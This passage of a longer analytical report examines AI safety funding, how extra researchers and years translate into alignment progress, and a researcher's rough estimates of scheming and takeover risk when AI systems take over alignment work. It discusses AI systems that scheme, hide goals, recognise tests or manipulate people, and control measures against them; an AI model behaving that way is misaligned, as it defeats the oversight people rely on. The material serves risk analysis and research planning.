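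That announcement, in February 2026, also promised a second round of grants, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Coefficient Giving recently gave $160 million to a single new alignment organisation, Resolution, more than four times what the whole UK project has awarded. A few decisions by one funder can therefore change the size of the field more than a government programme with more than a dozen partners.

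The charitable total is large for AI safety but small compared with giving for some other risks. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on reducing climate risk in 2023. Charitable funding for AI safety in 2026 would be between an eighth and a fifth of that.

All these totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could easily be the largest part. They also leave out some corporate gifts. In October 2026, for instance, Nvidia promised five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

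### Two denominators for the same spending

One common way to judge the size of the $1.85 billion in charitable safety funding is to compare it with capital spending, the money that companies put into long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Charitable safety funding is about 0.26% of the 2026 figure.

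Spending on AI research is the more relevant comparison for the race between alignment and capabilities. There appears to be no reliable public total, but a rough calculation shows why research spending must be much smaller than capital spending. If the data centres and chips last five years on average, one year's use of them costs $145 billion. If half of their computing power serves customers, the half used for research costs $72.5 billion. Salaries and other companies' research budgets would add to this, so $100 billion is a reasonable round number for an example.

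| Denominator | Amount | $1.85 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by four companies for 2026 | $725 billion | 0.26% |
| One year's use of those assets, if they last five years | $145 billion | 1.3% |
| The half used for research | $72.5 billion | 2.6% |
| All AI research, including salaries and other companies (assumed) | $100 billion | 1.9% |

The share in the last row is about seven times the share in the first, though both rows use the same figure for safety funding. Safety looks tiny next to capital spending because capital spending includes hardware that will still be running in 2030, and hardware used to answer customers' questions or run ordinary cloud services. None of that is research, so it is misleading to say that the industry spends almost $400 on making AI more capable for every dollar spent on safety.

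Research spending is the better denominator for estimating how much alignment work will exist when dangerous systems arrive, because capability research brings that date closer. The numerator should also include companies' own safety research. If companies spent 2% of an assumed $100 billion on it, that would add $2 billion and bring safety's share close to 4%.

Capital spending shows what the industry could afford. One per cent of the four companies' planned capital spending would be $7.25 billion, almost four times what charitable funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A government that wanted to pay for safety research with a levy on data centres would find that figure useful.

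### Whether the share is rising

Charitable safety funding rose from about 0.14% of the four companies' capital spending in 2025 to 0.26% a year later, nearly doubling its share. Even with the cautious funding total of $1.5 billion, the share rose to 0.21%.

The number of safety researchers has not kept pace with capital spending. If technical safety staff grew by another 26% in 2026 while capital spending grew by 77%, the number of safety researchers per billion dollars of capital spending fell by almost 30%. Funders can commit money much faster than organisations can hire, so safety funding can keep pace even when staffing does not. Coefficient Giving is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $68 million over three. Some researchers funded by the 2026 grants will not start until 2027 or 2028.

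Research has also grown less than funding because prices are rising. At $500,000 a year for each person, including computing power, $1.85 billion would pay for 3,700 people, more than three times as many as McAleese counted in the whole field, technical and non-technical. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for the best people. A bigger computing budget lets a researcher run more experiments, but a grant that mainly raises the salary of someone who already worked on alignment barely changes the amount of research.

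The rise in funding also depends heavily on one donor, since more than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. More donors may join it. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much new money could reach the field over the next decade, starting from an estimate that philanthropists of all kinds may have $37 billion to $100 billion a year to spend. Most of that will go to other causes, and Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its own impact is a shortage of staff, not money.

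Safety funding would have to keep growing very fast to hold its present share of capital spending. If capital spending grew by another 77% in 2027 and safety funding stayed at $1.85 billion, the share would fall back to its 2025 level of 0.14%.

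## How extra people and extra years turn into research progress

The new money for AI safety can pay for many more researchers, but a researcher still can't do five years of work in one year when each step depends on the last. Extra people and extra years can therefore produce very different amounts of progress, even when they add the same number of researcher-years.

### Ten people for one year, or one person for ten

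A researcher looking for a training method that removes hidden goals from an AI model might spend three months designing an experiment, six months training the model and three months analysing the results, then use what she has learned to design the next experiment. In ten years she could complete ten experiments, each building on the last. Ten researchers with one year could also run ten experiments, but none of them could use the others' results to design their own.

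The ten researchers would do better if the problem instead had ten known methods, one of which works. They could try them all in the first year, while the lone researcher might not reach the right one until year ten.

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when many processors share the work, and the same reasoning applies to research. If a fraction *f* of the work has to happen in sequence, and *N* people can divide up the rest, then:

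speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *N*)

Suppose a research programme would take one person 40 years, and a quarter of the work has to be done in sequence. Ten people would finish in 13 years and 100 people in a little over ten. No number of people could finish in less than ten years, because the sequential work takes that long by itself.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, made a similar point about alignment in 2022. In his invented example, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. A team of 40 could finish everything in 25 years, and a team of 4,000 could not finish any sooner.

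Soares used the example to argue against researchers who justify work on AI capabilities by saying it also helps alignment. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the alignment work. A breakthrough that completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings dangerous AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, which is too short to finish the four long pieces.

Growth economists, who study how research raises productivity, often use a smoother formula. Adapted to a team of constant size, it is:

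progress = *N*^λ × *T*

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *T* is the number of years, and λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent, which is at most 1 in this version. One unit is the progress one researcher makes alone in one year. If λ is 1, ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years both produce 10 units. If λ is 0.5, the ten people produce only 3.2 units, while the one person still produces 10. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many new ideas, because people duplicate one another's work or for some other reason.

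The two formulas differ most for very large teams. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 people make 100 times as much progress per year as one person. Under Amdahl's law, if a quarter of the work must be done in sequence, they finish at most four times as fast as one person. If alignment includes long chains of dependent steps, the λ formula overestimates how much huge workforces can speed it up, including the thousands of AI systems that developers might use as researchers.

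The smoother formula also treats every year as equally useful, which is unlikely. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. Starting early helps when many steps must be done in sequence, or when the work sets a field's direction or helps it grow. But researchers who start decades ahead may misjudge what the problem will look like, which is a reason to leave some of the work until later.

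### Which alignment problems need serial time

Soares expects the most serial part of alignment to be finding the right concepts, such as a theory of what it means for a mind to have a goal. He compares this to Einstein's work on general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, in which one person spent years rebuilding a subject's basic ideas. In his reading of history, a field often grows up around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation has to learn before anyone can see what should replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it.

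Long experiments also need serial time. To find out whether an AI agent's goals drift over a year of real work, researchers have to let it work for a year. A company can run 100 versions of that experiment at once, but if each round builds on the results of the last, it can fit only about five rounds into five years, or about eight into eight years.

Tests and engineering are easier to divide. A hundred people can write a hundred tests for scheming in the same month, while others build the software that runs them. Soares thinks that a very large number of people could even study an AI model's mind in parallel if they had good enough tools for looking inside it. His rule of thumb is that work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, and more serial the more it depends on a good theory. By that rule, much present alignment research falls in between.

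Critics have objected that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial. Engineering often speeds up when a government adds people and money, as in wartime. The reply is that engineers can divide up a job only once someone knows roughly what to build, and in 2022 Soares thought alignment was far from that stage. So the disagreement depends on how mature the field is. If aligning early human-level systems requires no deep breakthrough, as Anthropic's researchers argued in 2025, more of the remaining work is engineering.

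Critics also object that nobody has a reliable list of serial problems. A funder who puts every researcher on the supposed bottleneck might choose the wrong problem, and cheap parallel work could reveal the mistake. Other critics doubt that much serial alignment work can be done before AI becomes more capable, because they see alignment as an advanced branch of AI research that needs the rest of the field to develop first. If they are right, a delay is worth most after researchers have capable models to study, and an earlier delay mainly postpones the useful work.

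Even serial work may benefit from more people. The discussion thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts Soares's view for the sake of argument and asks for ways around it. Several people could, for example, attempt the same step independently and all move on once the fastest succeeds. If a conceptual step takes one person between one and five years, with every length in that range equally likely, the average is three years. With ten independent attempts, the fastest takes about 1.4 years on average. A chain of four steps then takes about five and a half years on average instead of twelve. The chain can never take less than four years, and the gain is smaller if all ten people trained in the same place and make the same mistakes.

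### From progress to a chance of success

Progress reduces the danger only if there is enough of it, and nobody knows how much is enough. The rest of the calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose alignment takes between 1 and 10,000 units of progress, and each order of magnitude is equally likely, so the amount needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000.

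| Progress when dangerous systems arrive | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0% |
| 10 units | 25% |
| 100 units | 50% |
| 1,000 units | 75% |
| 10,000 units | 100% |

Within this range, the chance of success is log₁₀(progress) / 4. Each doubling of progress adds log₁₀(2) / 4, or about 7.5 percentage points. Going from 10 units to 20 therefore raises the chance as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, though the second step takes a hundred times as much extra work.

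Owen Cotton-Barratt, also of the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often follow roughly this pattern. One of his examples was building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty even experts could misjudge by a factor of ten or more. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that this pattern assumes the problem's importance and tractability stay constant however much people have already spent on it. Tractability here means the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve.

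The imaginary company with 1,000 researchers has 50 people (5% of its staff) working on alignment, and dangerous systems arrive in five years. It could raise that share to 20% (200 people) or gain three more years through a delay.

| Alignment researchers and years | Chance of success if λ = 1 | Chance of success if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, five years | 60% | 39% |
| 200 people, five years | 75% | 46% |
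| 50 people, eight years | 65% | 44% |
| 200 people, eight years | 80% | 51% |

The larger share adds 15 points if λ is 1 and 7.5 if λ is 0.5. The three extra years add about 5 points in both cases, because λ applies only to the number of people. The two options add the same amount when λ is about 0.34, and the extra years add more when λ is lower.

The gains in the table are more informative than the percentages, which come directly from the invented range. The chance of failure is also not the same as the takeover risk, because a misaligned system might never get the opportunity to seize power, and a company might have a working alignment method but fail to use it.

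The comparison also understates the benefit of the delay, because it leaves out the company's other 950 researchers. If they all worked on alignment during the three extra years, the delay would add about 28 points with λ at 1 and 14 with λ at 0.5, nearly twice as much as the larger share. In practice, many of them would need time to learn the subject. The larger share would also add almost 2 more points, because moving 150 people out of capability research stretches five years to about 5.9.

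Work the field has already done reduces the gain from either option. If the company starts with the equivalent of ten years of its present alignment work, three more years increase the final total by only a fifth and add 2 points. Quadrupling the team for the five years adds 7.5 points if λ is 1 and 3 points if λ is 0.5.

### Narrower ranges and missing insights

Better knowledge of how hard alignment is would change these numbers a lot. If researchers learned that alignment takes between 100 and 1,000 units, each doubling within that range would add 30 percentage points to the chance of success. With λ at 1, the company would have a 40% chance of success at first, 60% with three more years and 100% with four times the people.

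If they learned that alignment takes between 1,000 and 10,000 units, either change alone would leave the company with at most 1,000 units and no chance of success. Both changes together would produce 1,600 units and a 20% chance, so efforts can be worth making together even when each looks useless alone.

A wider range makes extra work less valuable. If alignment could take anywhere between 1 and 100 million units of work, a doubling adds less than 4 points. The gains also shrink if there is a chance that ordinary product work is already enough, or that no realistic amount of research would be. Someone who gives each of these possibilities a 25% chance should halve every gain in the original comparison.

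The calculation changes again if the problem needs one missing insight. If each of the 50 researchers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it in any given year, the group has a 22% chance of finding it in five years and a 33% chance in eight. With 200 researchers, the five-year chance rises to 63%. Hiring looks excellent here because each new researcher is as likely to find the insight as the existing ones.

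But perhaps only five people in the world have the right background, all of them already work on the problem, and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year. Together they also have a 22% chance in five years and a 33% chance in eight, but in this case the 150 new colleagues would not raise these chances.

In an optimistic essay on the growth of alignment research, Woods and Ace suggest that one of the field's new researchers might be just a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter objected that the number of people in a field is not a good measure of its progress. Each view fits one of the two cases above, and nobody can tell in advance which case applies to alignment.

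Extending a delay also doesn't help if it is still too short to finish the necessary work. In Soares's example, the four longest pieces take 25 years each, so researchers couldn't finish any of them in five years or even eight. In that case, a delay helps only if it lasts until all the necessary pieces are ready. Models in which risk falls at a constant rate for each year of waiting have no such threshold.

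### Measured returns in other fields

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from Bloom and colleagues, who divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. They measured the number of researchers as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which is how many such workers the money could have hired.

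In the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling roughly every two years, but by 2014 that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity also fell by most measures for crop yields and medical research, though by one measure cotton research became more productive.

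These results are easy to misread because they measure output as percentage improvement, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Alignment researchers need to solve a particular problem before a deadline, rather than improve something by a fixed percentage every year.

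The paper also estimates β (beta), which measures how quickly further improvement becomes harder as a technology advances. It is 3.4 for the US economy and only 0.2 for chips. The paper's equation implies that doubling all the research effort so far would eventually raise the economy's productivity by about 23%, but chip density about 32-fold. Measured research productivity fell steeply for chips because companies added so many researchers, even though each unit of effort still achieved a great deal. So a fall in measured research productivity doesn't mean that extra researchers are a waste.

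The illustration's range of 1 to 10,000 units already allows for later steps being much harder than earlier ones. The effect of having more people work at the same time depends on λ, and economists disagree widely about its value. Bloom and colleagues found no consensus, and used 1 in their main analysis and 0.75 as a check. They noted that λ could exceed 1 if researchers help one another enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of how AI could speed up technological change, adopts their 0.75 and notes that it is hard to separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas running out.

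Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and got an average of only about 0.2. At that value, doubling the inputs to research increases its output by 15%. They found some evidence of publication bias, so the published studies may not be typical. Studies that measured inputs by labour also gave higher values, so 0.2 may be too low when the input is the number of researchers.

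| Value of λ | Progress from four times the people | Points added in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (main analysis by Bloom and colleagues) | 4 times | 15 |
| 0.75 (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2.8 times | 11 |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 2 times | 7.5 |
| 0.2 (average from Sequeira and Neves) | 1.3 times | 3 |

Three extra years add 5 points in every row. Quadrupling the number of people adds less than that only in the last row. All the published values come from other fields, often from whole economies.

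Bloom and colleagues suggest that crowding and a shortage of talent are more serious when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Anthropic's staff moves of late 2026 are a sudden increase. Some of the people who moved will need training from existing specialists, and all of them will compete for the same chips. A gradual increase over five years would probably produce more progress per person, but much of it would come later.

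Nobody appears to have measured λ for alignment research, or progress in the field as a whole. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how difficult this is even in fields where progress is easier to measure. One of its case studies is Stockfish, a chess program whose developers can measure exactly how much less computing power a new version needs to play at a given level. Yet it is unclear whether to count only the few people who work on the best chess programs as research input, or everyone who works on game-playing software. More computing power for experiments may also explain part of the improvement. The paper reports that, in practice, there may be no measure of research input that predicts progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect. The data are too weak to conclude from this that research is useless.

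The inputs to alignment research are at least as uncertain as those in chess, and the output is harder to measure. Counts of researchers and papers don't show how much of the problem has been solved. A falling rate of bad behaviour on a fixed test would be better evidence of progress, unless the model had learned to recognise the test.

Stockfish also improved unevenly, in small steps for years and then with a jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A trend fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted that jump, and extrapolating from present alignment research could fail in the same way.

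### Work that companies would have done anyway

The calculation so far assumes that extra safety work adds to the total. One argument against this assumption, made in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, is that the extra work may displace work that companies would otherwise have done themselves after a visible warning.

Under this argument, a company pays for safety work as long as another dollar spent on it brings more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a non-profit gives the company a good way to stop its agents from attacking other businesses, the company no longer has to pay for one. If it spends the savings on capabilities, the gift slightly speeds up AI development.

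Warnings strengthen the effect because an incident alarms companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety effort. That effort makes incidents rarer, so people worry less and the effort falls again. A donor who prevents the next incident may also prevent the hiring, law or treaty that would have followed it.

A variation on the earlier example shows how much this could matter. A company has 50 alignment researchers, and donors pay for another 150 outside it. With λ at 1, the 200 people do 1,000 researcher-years in five years, which adds 15 points compared with the 50 alone. But suppose that, without the donors, an incident would have led the company to hire 120 more people immediately. The donors then increase the total only from 850 to 1,000 researcher-years, which adds less than 2 points. If the incident would instead have come after three years, the company would have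 reached only 490 researcher-years without the donors, so they add almost 8 points.

The argument therefore works only if the company is willing and able to do similar work itself, and starts soon enough for the work to be useful. The problem must also produce warnings that people notice and survive. Finally, the donors' contribution must be smaller than the company's response would have been, because any work beyond that is a real addition.

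Scheming can easily break the second condition. A scheming system produces few warnings, so a company could feel safe and spend little on the problem until it was too late. The argument also stops applying once AI systems are able to take over, because the next failure might be a takeover.

Several kinds of work are mostly exempt. Research on how to align much more capable systems, or on how countries could verify a treaty, has little effect on the incidents that present systems cause, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for it. Policy advocates gain from a warning, because they can have a proposal ready when politicians start to look for one. Tests that expose misalignment can alarm people usefully, but they can also let a company quietly fix a small problem before anyone outside hears about it.

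Measures to control misaligned AI systems are the hardest case. There are much stronger reasons to research them than to leave them switched off. The argument implies that strong controls might suppress useful warnings before AI systems are able to take over. Controls become essential once systems could take over without them, so it would follow that researchers should develop them now and companies should wait to use them. But nobody knows when systems will reach that point, and a company needs practice to run controls well. Deliberately leaving a system less protected also exposes outsiders to harm in the hope that the harm will be useful.

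A company may also respond to better safety by taking more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* separates this from displacement, in which a company does less safety work of its own. In the essay's basic model, an AI developer wants more capability but also wants to avoid a catastrophe. Doubling safety work lets it double its capabilities at the same level of risk. If its staff consider a world without AI as bad as a catastrophe, they double capabilities, and the safety work has no effect on the chance of survival. If they think a world without AI would be better than a catastrophe, which the essay describes as more typical, extra safety work can increase the risk because it leads them to build something they would otherwise not have built.

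Early aircraft show how that can happen. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes in total. Once people were flying regularly, further safety work made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly in response. The model's extreme results depend on assuming that more capability always brings large additional benefits. The essay takes no position on whether risk compensation is a large effect in AI.

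OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses to the events of 2026 support part of the displacement argument, because they show that incidents can lead companies to put in more effort. However, much of Anthropic's new work was on security, where the danger was already visible, and neither company's response shows that it would have put as much effort into addressing scheming.

Displacement is therefore a strong reason to discount donations for work that a company's customers already demand, but a much weaker reason to discount donations for research on systems that don't exist yet. Even work that a company would have done eventually can be worth funding if other research depends on it. For example, if donors fund a reliable test for hidden goals in 2027 that the company would otherwise have built after an incident in 2029, researchers who need the test can start two years earlier.

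## Whether a small fixed share can keep up once AIs do the research

Once AI systems can do alignment research themselves, a company that reserves 5% of its effort for alignment might have 100,000 AI researchers working on it instead of 50 people. The other 95% would also grow, and would go into building systems that are harder to align. So whether the small share keeps up depends on how much progress the same amount of labour produces in each kind of research.

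One attempt to work this out came from an online dispute about a book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone. *The title is reasonable*, an online essay, defended that claim. In response, an AI safety researcher objected that AI systems might do a vast amount of alignment work before anyone builds superintelligence, so people's understanding by then would be nothing like today's. Another participant doubted that AI systems could do so much without a substantial slowdown. The researcher replied with a rough calculation, conceding that he had never analysed the question properly.

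He assumed that a company always spends 5% of its resources on safety-relevant alignment work and never slows down for long. That is probably more than OpenAI spends, since the middle estimate of its narrow share was 1.8% of research staff.

With a 5% share, alignment gets one unit of effort for every 19 that go to capabilities. If capability researchers need 1,900 units to reach the next level of ability, alignment researchers have 100 units in which to learn how to make that level safe. They keep up if the job takes 100 units and fall behind if it takes 500. Redwood Research calls the extra effort a tax, which it measures as a percentage of the capability effort. The tax determines the share a company needs:

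| Alignment effort needed per 100 units of capability effort | Share of total effort needed |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

Redwood Research thinks the tax could be negligible or as high as the figure in the last row. It expects the tax to fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, because it thinks alignment research gains more from extra thinking than capability research does and depends less on computing power. Nobody has measured this for the systems that matter.

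### The years before handoff

The researcher split the future at the point where AI systems become capable enough to take over all safety work. For the calculation he put that point in late 2030, five years after he was writing. A year earlier, AI would write code better than the best human engineers. A year before that, it would already make the labour in AI research about three times as productive. He guessed more cautiously at the average effect on safety research:

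| Period | Calendar years | Speed of safety research | Research-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to late 2028 | 3 | 1× | 3 |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 | 1 | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Late 2029 to late 2030 | 1 | 4× | 4 |
| Total | 5 | | 9.5 |

AI therefore almost doubles the amount of research done in five years. About two thirds of that research happens in the last two years, when researchers can study models close to the ones they will have to trust. The total leaves out growth in the number of researchers. It also assumes that the AI systems aren't scheming while they help, and that companies are moderately good at getting useful work out of them.

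Two things could still go wrong at handoff, and one is that the AI systems might be scheming. The researcher put the chance of this at 40% if nobody tries to prevent it. He guessed that a 5% share, spent on the right problems, would cut the chance to about 15%, but he put it at 25% if companies direct the money as he expects. He counted a handoff to scheming systems as an immediate loss, because humans could no longer correct it.

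The systems might also be honest but unfit for the job. For example, they might be excellent at programming but unable to tell a sound argument about alignment from one that is merely persuasive. He put the chance of this kind of failure at 20% with good allocation and 60% with the allocation he expected.

From these guesses he reached a total risk of about 25% with good allocation and 70% with the default. The 70% follows from them, since a 25% chance of scheming plus a 60% chance of failure in the other 75% of cases makes 70%. But the same calculation for good allocation gives 32%, from a 15% chance of scheming plus a 20% chance of failure in the other 85% of cases. The total could be 25% if the two failures overlapped, so that most of the scheming systems would have been unfit anyway, but the 20% seems to apply only to systems that are not scheming.

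He later added a note that 60% was too pessimistic, but he gave no new number and said he didn't know what he thought overall. The total risk depends heavily on what replaces the 60%. With a 25% chance of scheming, the total is 55% if the chance of an unfit handoff is 40%, and 40% if that chance is 20%.

### What good allocation is worth

The company spends 5% under both allocations, so on the original guesses, better allocation alone reduces the risk by 38 percentage points. Most of that reduction comes from preparing properly for handoff. Improving only that preparation would cut the risk from 70% to 40%, while improving only the work on scheming would cut it to 66%.

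However, part of this difference has little to do with research. The 60% includes cases in which a safety team never hands over its work to AI systems, or never seriously prepares to. In some of those cases, the company would be following another plan, which might succeed. The researcher said this made his total look worse than the real situation.

In 2025 he thought existing safety research was not very well aimed at either problem, though he expected this to improve. The small number of conference papers on scheming fits that view.

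Redwood Research gives reasons why companies would direct their effort badly. Customers want AI systems that do well on tasks that are moderately hard to check, so companies will do some of the necessary alignment work to sell their products. But a scheming system looks at least as good to a customer as an honest one. Customers also give companies little reason to improve an AI system's judgement on questions with almost no feedback, such as whether an alignment method will still work on a much smarter model.

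An AI system with good judgement might tell the company's staff that the company is being reckless. If this embarrassed the company, it might train the system to stop saying so, and damage the judgement the system needs before handoff.

To improve the allocation, Redwood Research suggests training AI systems on messy conceptual work, including forecasting and other tasks that people can score, and then testing whether the skill carries over to questions nobody can score. It also recommends handing off work to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme. A company that spends its safety budget on making ever more powerful systems look well behaved would be doing nearly the opposite of what Redwood recommends.

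### Twenty years of research in a few weeks

If the handoff succeeds, the new AI researchers have to keep each generation of AI aligned while 95% of the company's resources go into making the next one more capable. As a simple rule, the researcher assumed that they find an alignment method that keeps working if more than 100,000 AI systems can each do the equivalent of 20 years of sequential research before capabilities rise by three standard deviations. Under this rule, AI takes over if they can't.

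A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is, so a member three standard deviations above average is usually exceptional. He introduced the rule as a "really stupid guess" and didn't specify which group he meant.

If the AI systems work at 40 times human speed, they need half a year to do 20 years of research. He thought there was a 65% chance that capabilities would rise by three standard deviations in less than half a year, so if their speed stayed constant, the AI researchers would probably finish too late.

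But they would not stay at that speed. He guessed that systems one standard deviation more capable would be about three times as productive, and systems two standard deviations more capable about ten times. He concluded that the researchers need only about 0.05 years, or 18 days, but didn't show how he got there. The result depends on how the speed rises:

| Speed of the AI researchers | Average, relative to a human | Time for 20 years of research |
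|---|---|---|
| 40× throughout | 40× | 6 months |
| 40×, then 120×, then 400×, for a third of the time each | 187× | 39 days |
| A smooth rise, by about 3.2 times per standard deviation | 355× | 21 days |
| 400× throughout | 400× | 18 days |

Only the last row gives exactly 0.05 years, and it is calculated by giving the first systems a speed that only their successors have. The smooth rise gives a close result, so 0.05 years is reasonable if every small improvement in capability immediately helps alignment research. If alignment researchers instead have to wait for each new model to be finished, they need about twice as long.

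The faster successors are also the systems that need aligning. In the second row, the first AI systems finish about 1.4 years of research before the next generation replaces them, and that generation adds 4.3 years. Systems two standard deviations above the first ones do the remaining 14.3 years, so the company has to trust them with alignment when less than six of the 20 years of research are done. If the company spends a month testing each generation before trusting it, most of the speed-up disappears.

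The researcher estimated a success rate of about 80% if 18 days were required, because he thought capabilities would probably take longer than that to rise so far. If speed were the only risk, his numbers would imply a 20% chance that the rise takes less than 18 days, a 45% chance that it takes between 18 days and six months, and a 35% chance that it takes longer. If the middle 45% is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, raising the requirement to 39 days cuts the success rate to about 65%.

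He gave no combined figure for the two stages. If both have to succeed, the chance of success is 54% with good allocation (68% × 80%) and 24% with the default (30% × 80%). He withdrew his 60% estimate for the chance of an unfit handoff, and using 40% instead raises the default figure to 36%. All the inputs are one person's quick guesses, and he excluded the possibility that a company would slow down when its AI systems warned it to.

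Redwood Research is more optimistic about the second stage when it includes that possibility. It guesses that AI systems with a good start would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as a month. They could use the month for safety work, and they might gain more time by persuading governments or rival companies to slow down.

### How much labour there is, and how much it can do

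The participant whose doubts had prompted the calculation pointed out that it used smaller numbers than the researcher had used earlier in the discussion. The researcher had talked about a million AI systems each working for 100 years, or 100 million years of work. The calculation required 100,000 systems each working for 20 years, or 2 million years, a fiftieth as much. The researcher answered that the larger figure was an example of a situation completely unlike the present, and that the smaller one was closer to his best guess at how much work would remove most of the risk. He also said that a factor of 50 was within his margin of error.

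The serial part of that factor matters most. With a smooth rise in speed, 100 years of research takes about 103 days instead of 21. Under the same logarithmic spread as before, this lowers the chance of success from about 80% to 46%. The number of AI systems matters less if they duplicate one another's work. If the duplication exponent from the previous section is 0.5, ten times as many systems make about three times as much progress. The researcher thought very capable AI systems might coordinate well enough to avoid this loss.

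A company that gave alignment 2% of its AI workforce instead of 5% would also have fewer AI researchers working on it in parallel, but they would think just as fast. If 5% is 100,000 systems, 2% is 40,000. So on this model, a small share does less harm than a short takeoff.

Experiments limit the speed further. Suppose a tenth of the time in alignment research goes to training runs and tests that don't get faster. By Amdahl's law, researchers who think 40 times as fast would then finish their work only about eight times as fast, and 20 years of research would take about two and a half years. The researcher partly allowed for shortages of computing power when he guessed how much faster later systems would be, but he applied the initial factor of 40 in full.

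*The title is reasonable* raises a different doubt, about whether a company could safely get AI systems to do this work at all. An AI system that can do years of creative research has to set its own subgoals and find ways around obstacles, and the essay argues that such a system will do better at its goals when it is less obedient. Alignment is also an especially dangerous subject to give it, because it has to think about how to make a smarter version of itself and learn enough about what people want and how they judge AI systems that it could manipulate them. The essay allows that a small number of closely watched systems could do useful work, but not thousands of them running for subjective years.

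The researcher agreed that the real dispute was whether anyone could safely get these systems to do the work. The chance of scheming in his first stage covers part of this danger. If the essay is right that obedience becomes harder to maintain as systems get smarter and do longer research, 15% is too low even with good allocation, and the second stage needs to include a separate chance that aligned systems become misaligned along the way.

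### Whether alignment research has worse feedback

Another critic thought the calculation was too pessimistic, because by the time of handoff capability research will also involve long projects and hard judgements, and companies will have to build AI systems with good judgement to do it. The critic saw no reason why systems that are good at capability research would be bad at alignment, once scheming is ruled out. A similar argument is that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking, so the market will reward AI systems that are good at it.

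Google DeepMind has made a related assumption. According to the forum user rohinmshah, the company's paper on its approach to safety mentions that if AI greatly accelerates capabilities, safety work could accelerate greatly to match. He compares using AI researchers to hiring people, where an employer also risks choosing someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. He accepts that the risk is more severe with AI.

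The researcher replied that capability research has better feedback, because someone who studies scheming in a much more capable model has to find what the model is trying to hide. He also worried that a large population of AI researchers could drift into bad ideas over years of subjective time. If this ruined only safety research in 10% of cases and only capability research in another 10%, the capability failures would not fully make up for the safety failures, because the latter would add up to 10 percentage points of takeover risk.

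The critic thought drift would usually affect both kinds of research or neither, since the same AI systems do both. He agreed that capability research has better feedback now, but he thought this was mainly because capability researchers can work on existing models while alignment researchers wait for future ones. That handicap should shrink as the dangerous models arrive. He conceded the point about scheming, but noted that much alignment work doesn't require a real schemer. Researchers can use ordinary models to improve methods for supervising AI work or to learn to read a model's internal workings. They can test control methods on a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

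How much this reply helps depends on which kind of alignment research is the bottleneck. If better interpretability tools are enough, alignment research may get nearly as good feedback as capability research. But if the final step is to decide whether a particular model is hiding its goals, researchers will still have to make a judgement that nobody can check, even with better tools.

### Slow takeoff and hard alignment may go together

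The calculation treats the speed of takeoff as uncertain and the amount of alignment work as fixed at 20 years. One participant pointed out that the two probably vary together. If researchers can learn little about large models from small experiments, AI systems will make slow progress on capabilities, which leaves more time, but they will need that time because their progress on alignment will also be slow.

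In a simplified example, takeoff lasts either two or twelve months, and alignment takes the AI researchers either one or six months, with both values equally likely in each case. If the two durations are unrelated, alignment has a 75% chance of finishing in time, because it fails in only one of the four combinations, a two-month takeoff with a six-month alignment problem. If a two-month takeoff always comes with a one-month problem, and a twelve-month takeoff with a six-month problem, that combination never occurs and alignment always finishes in time.

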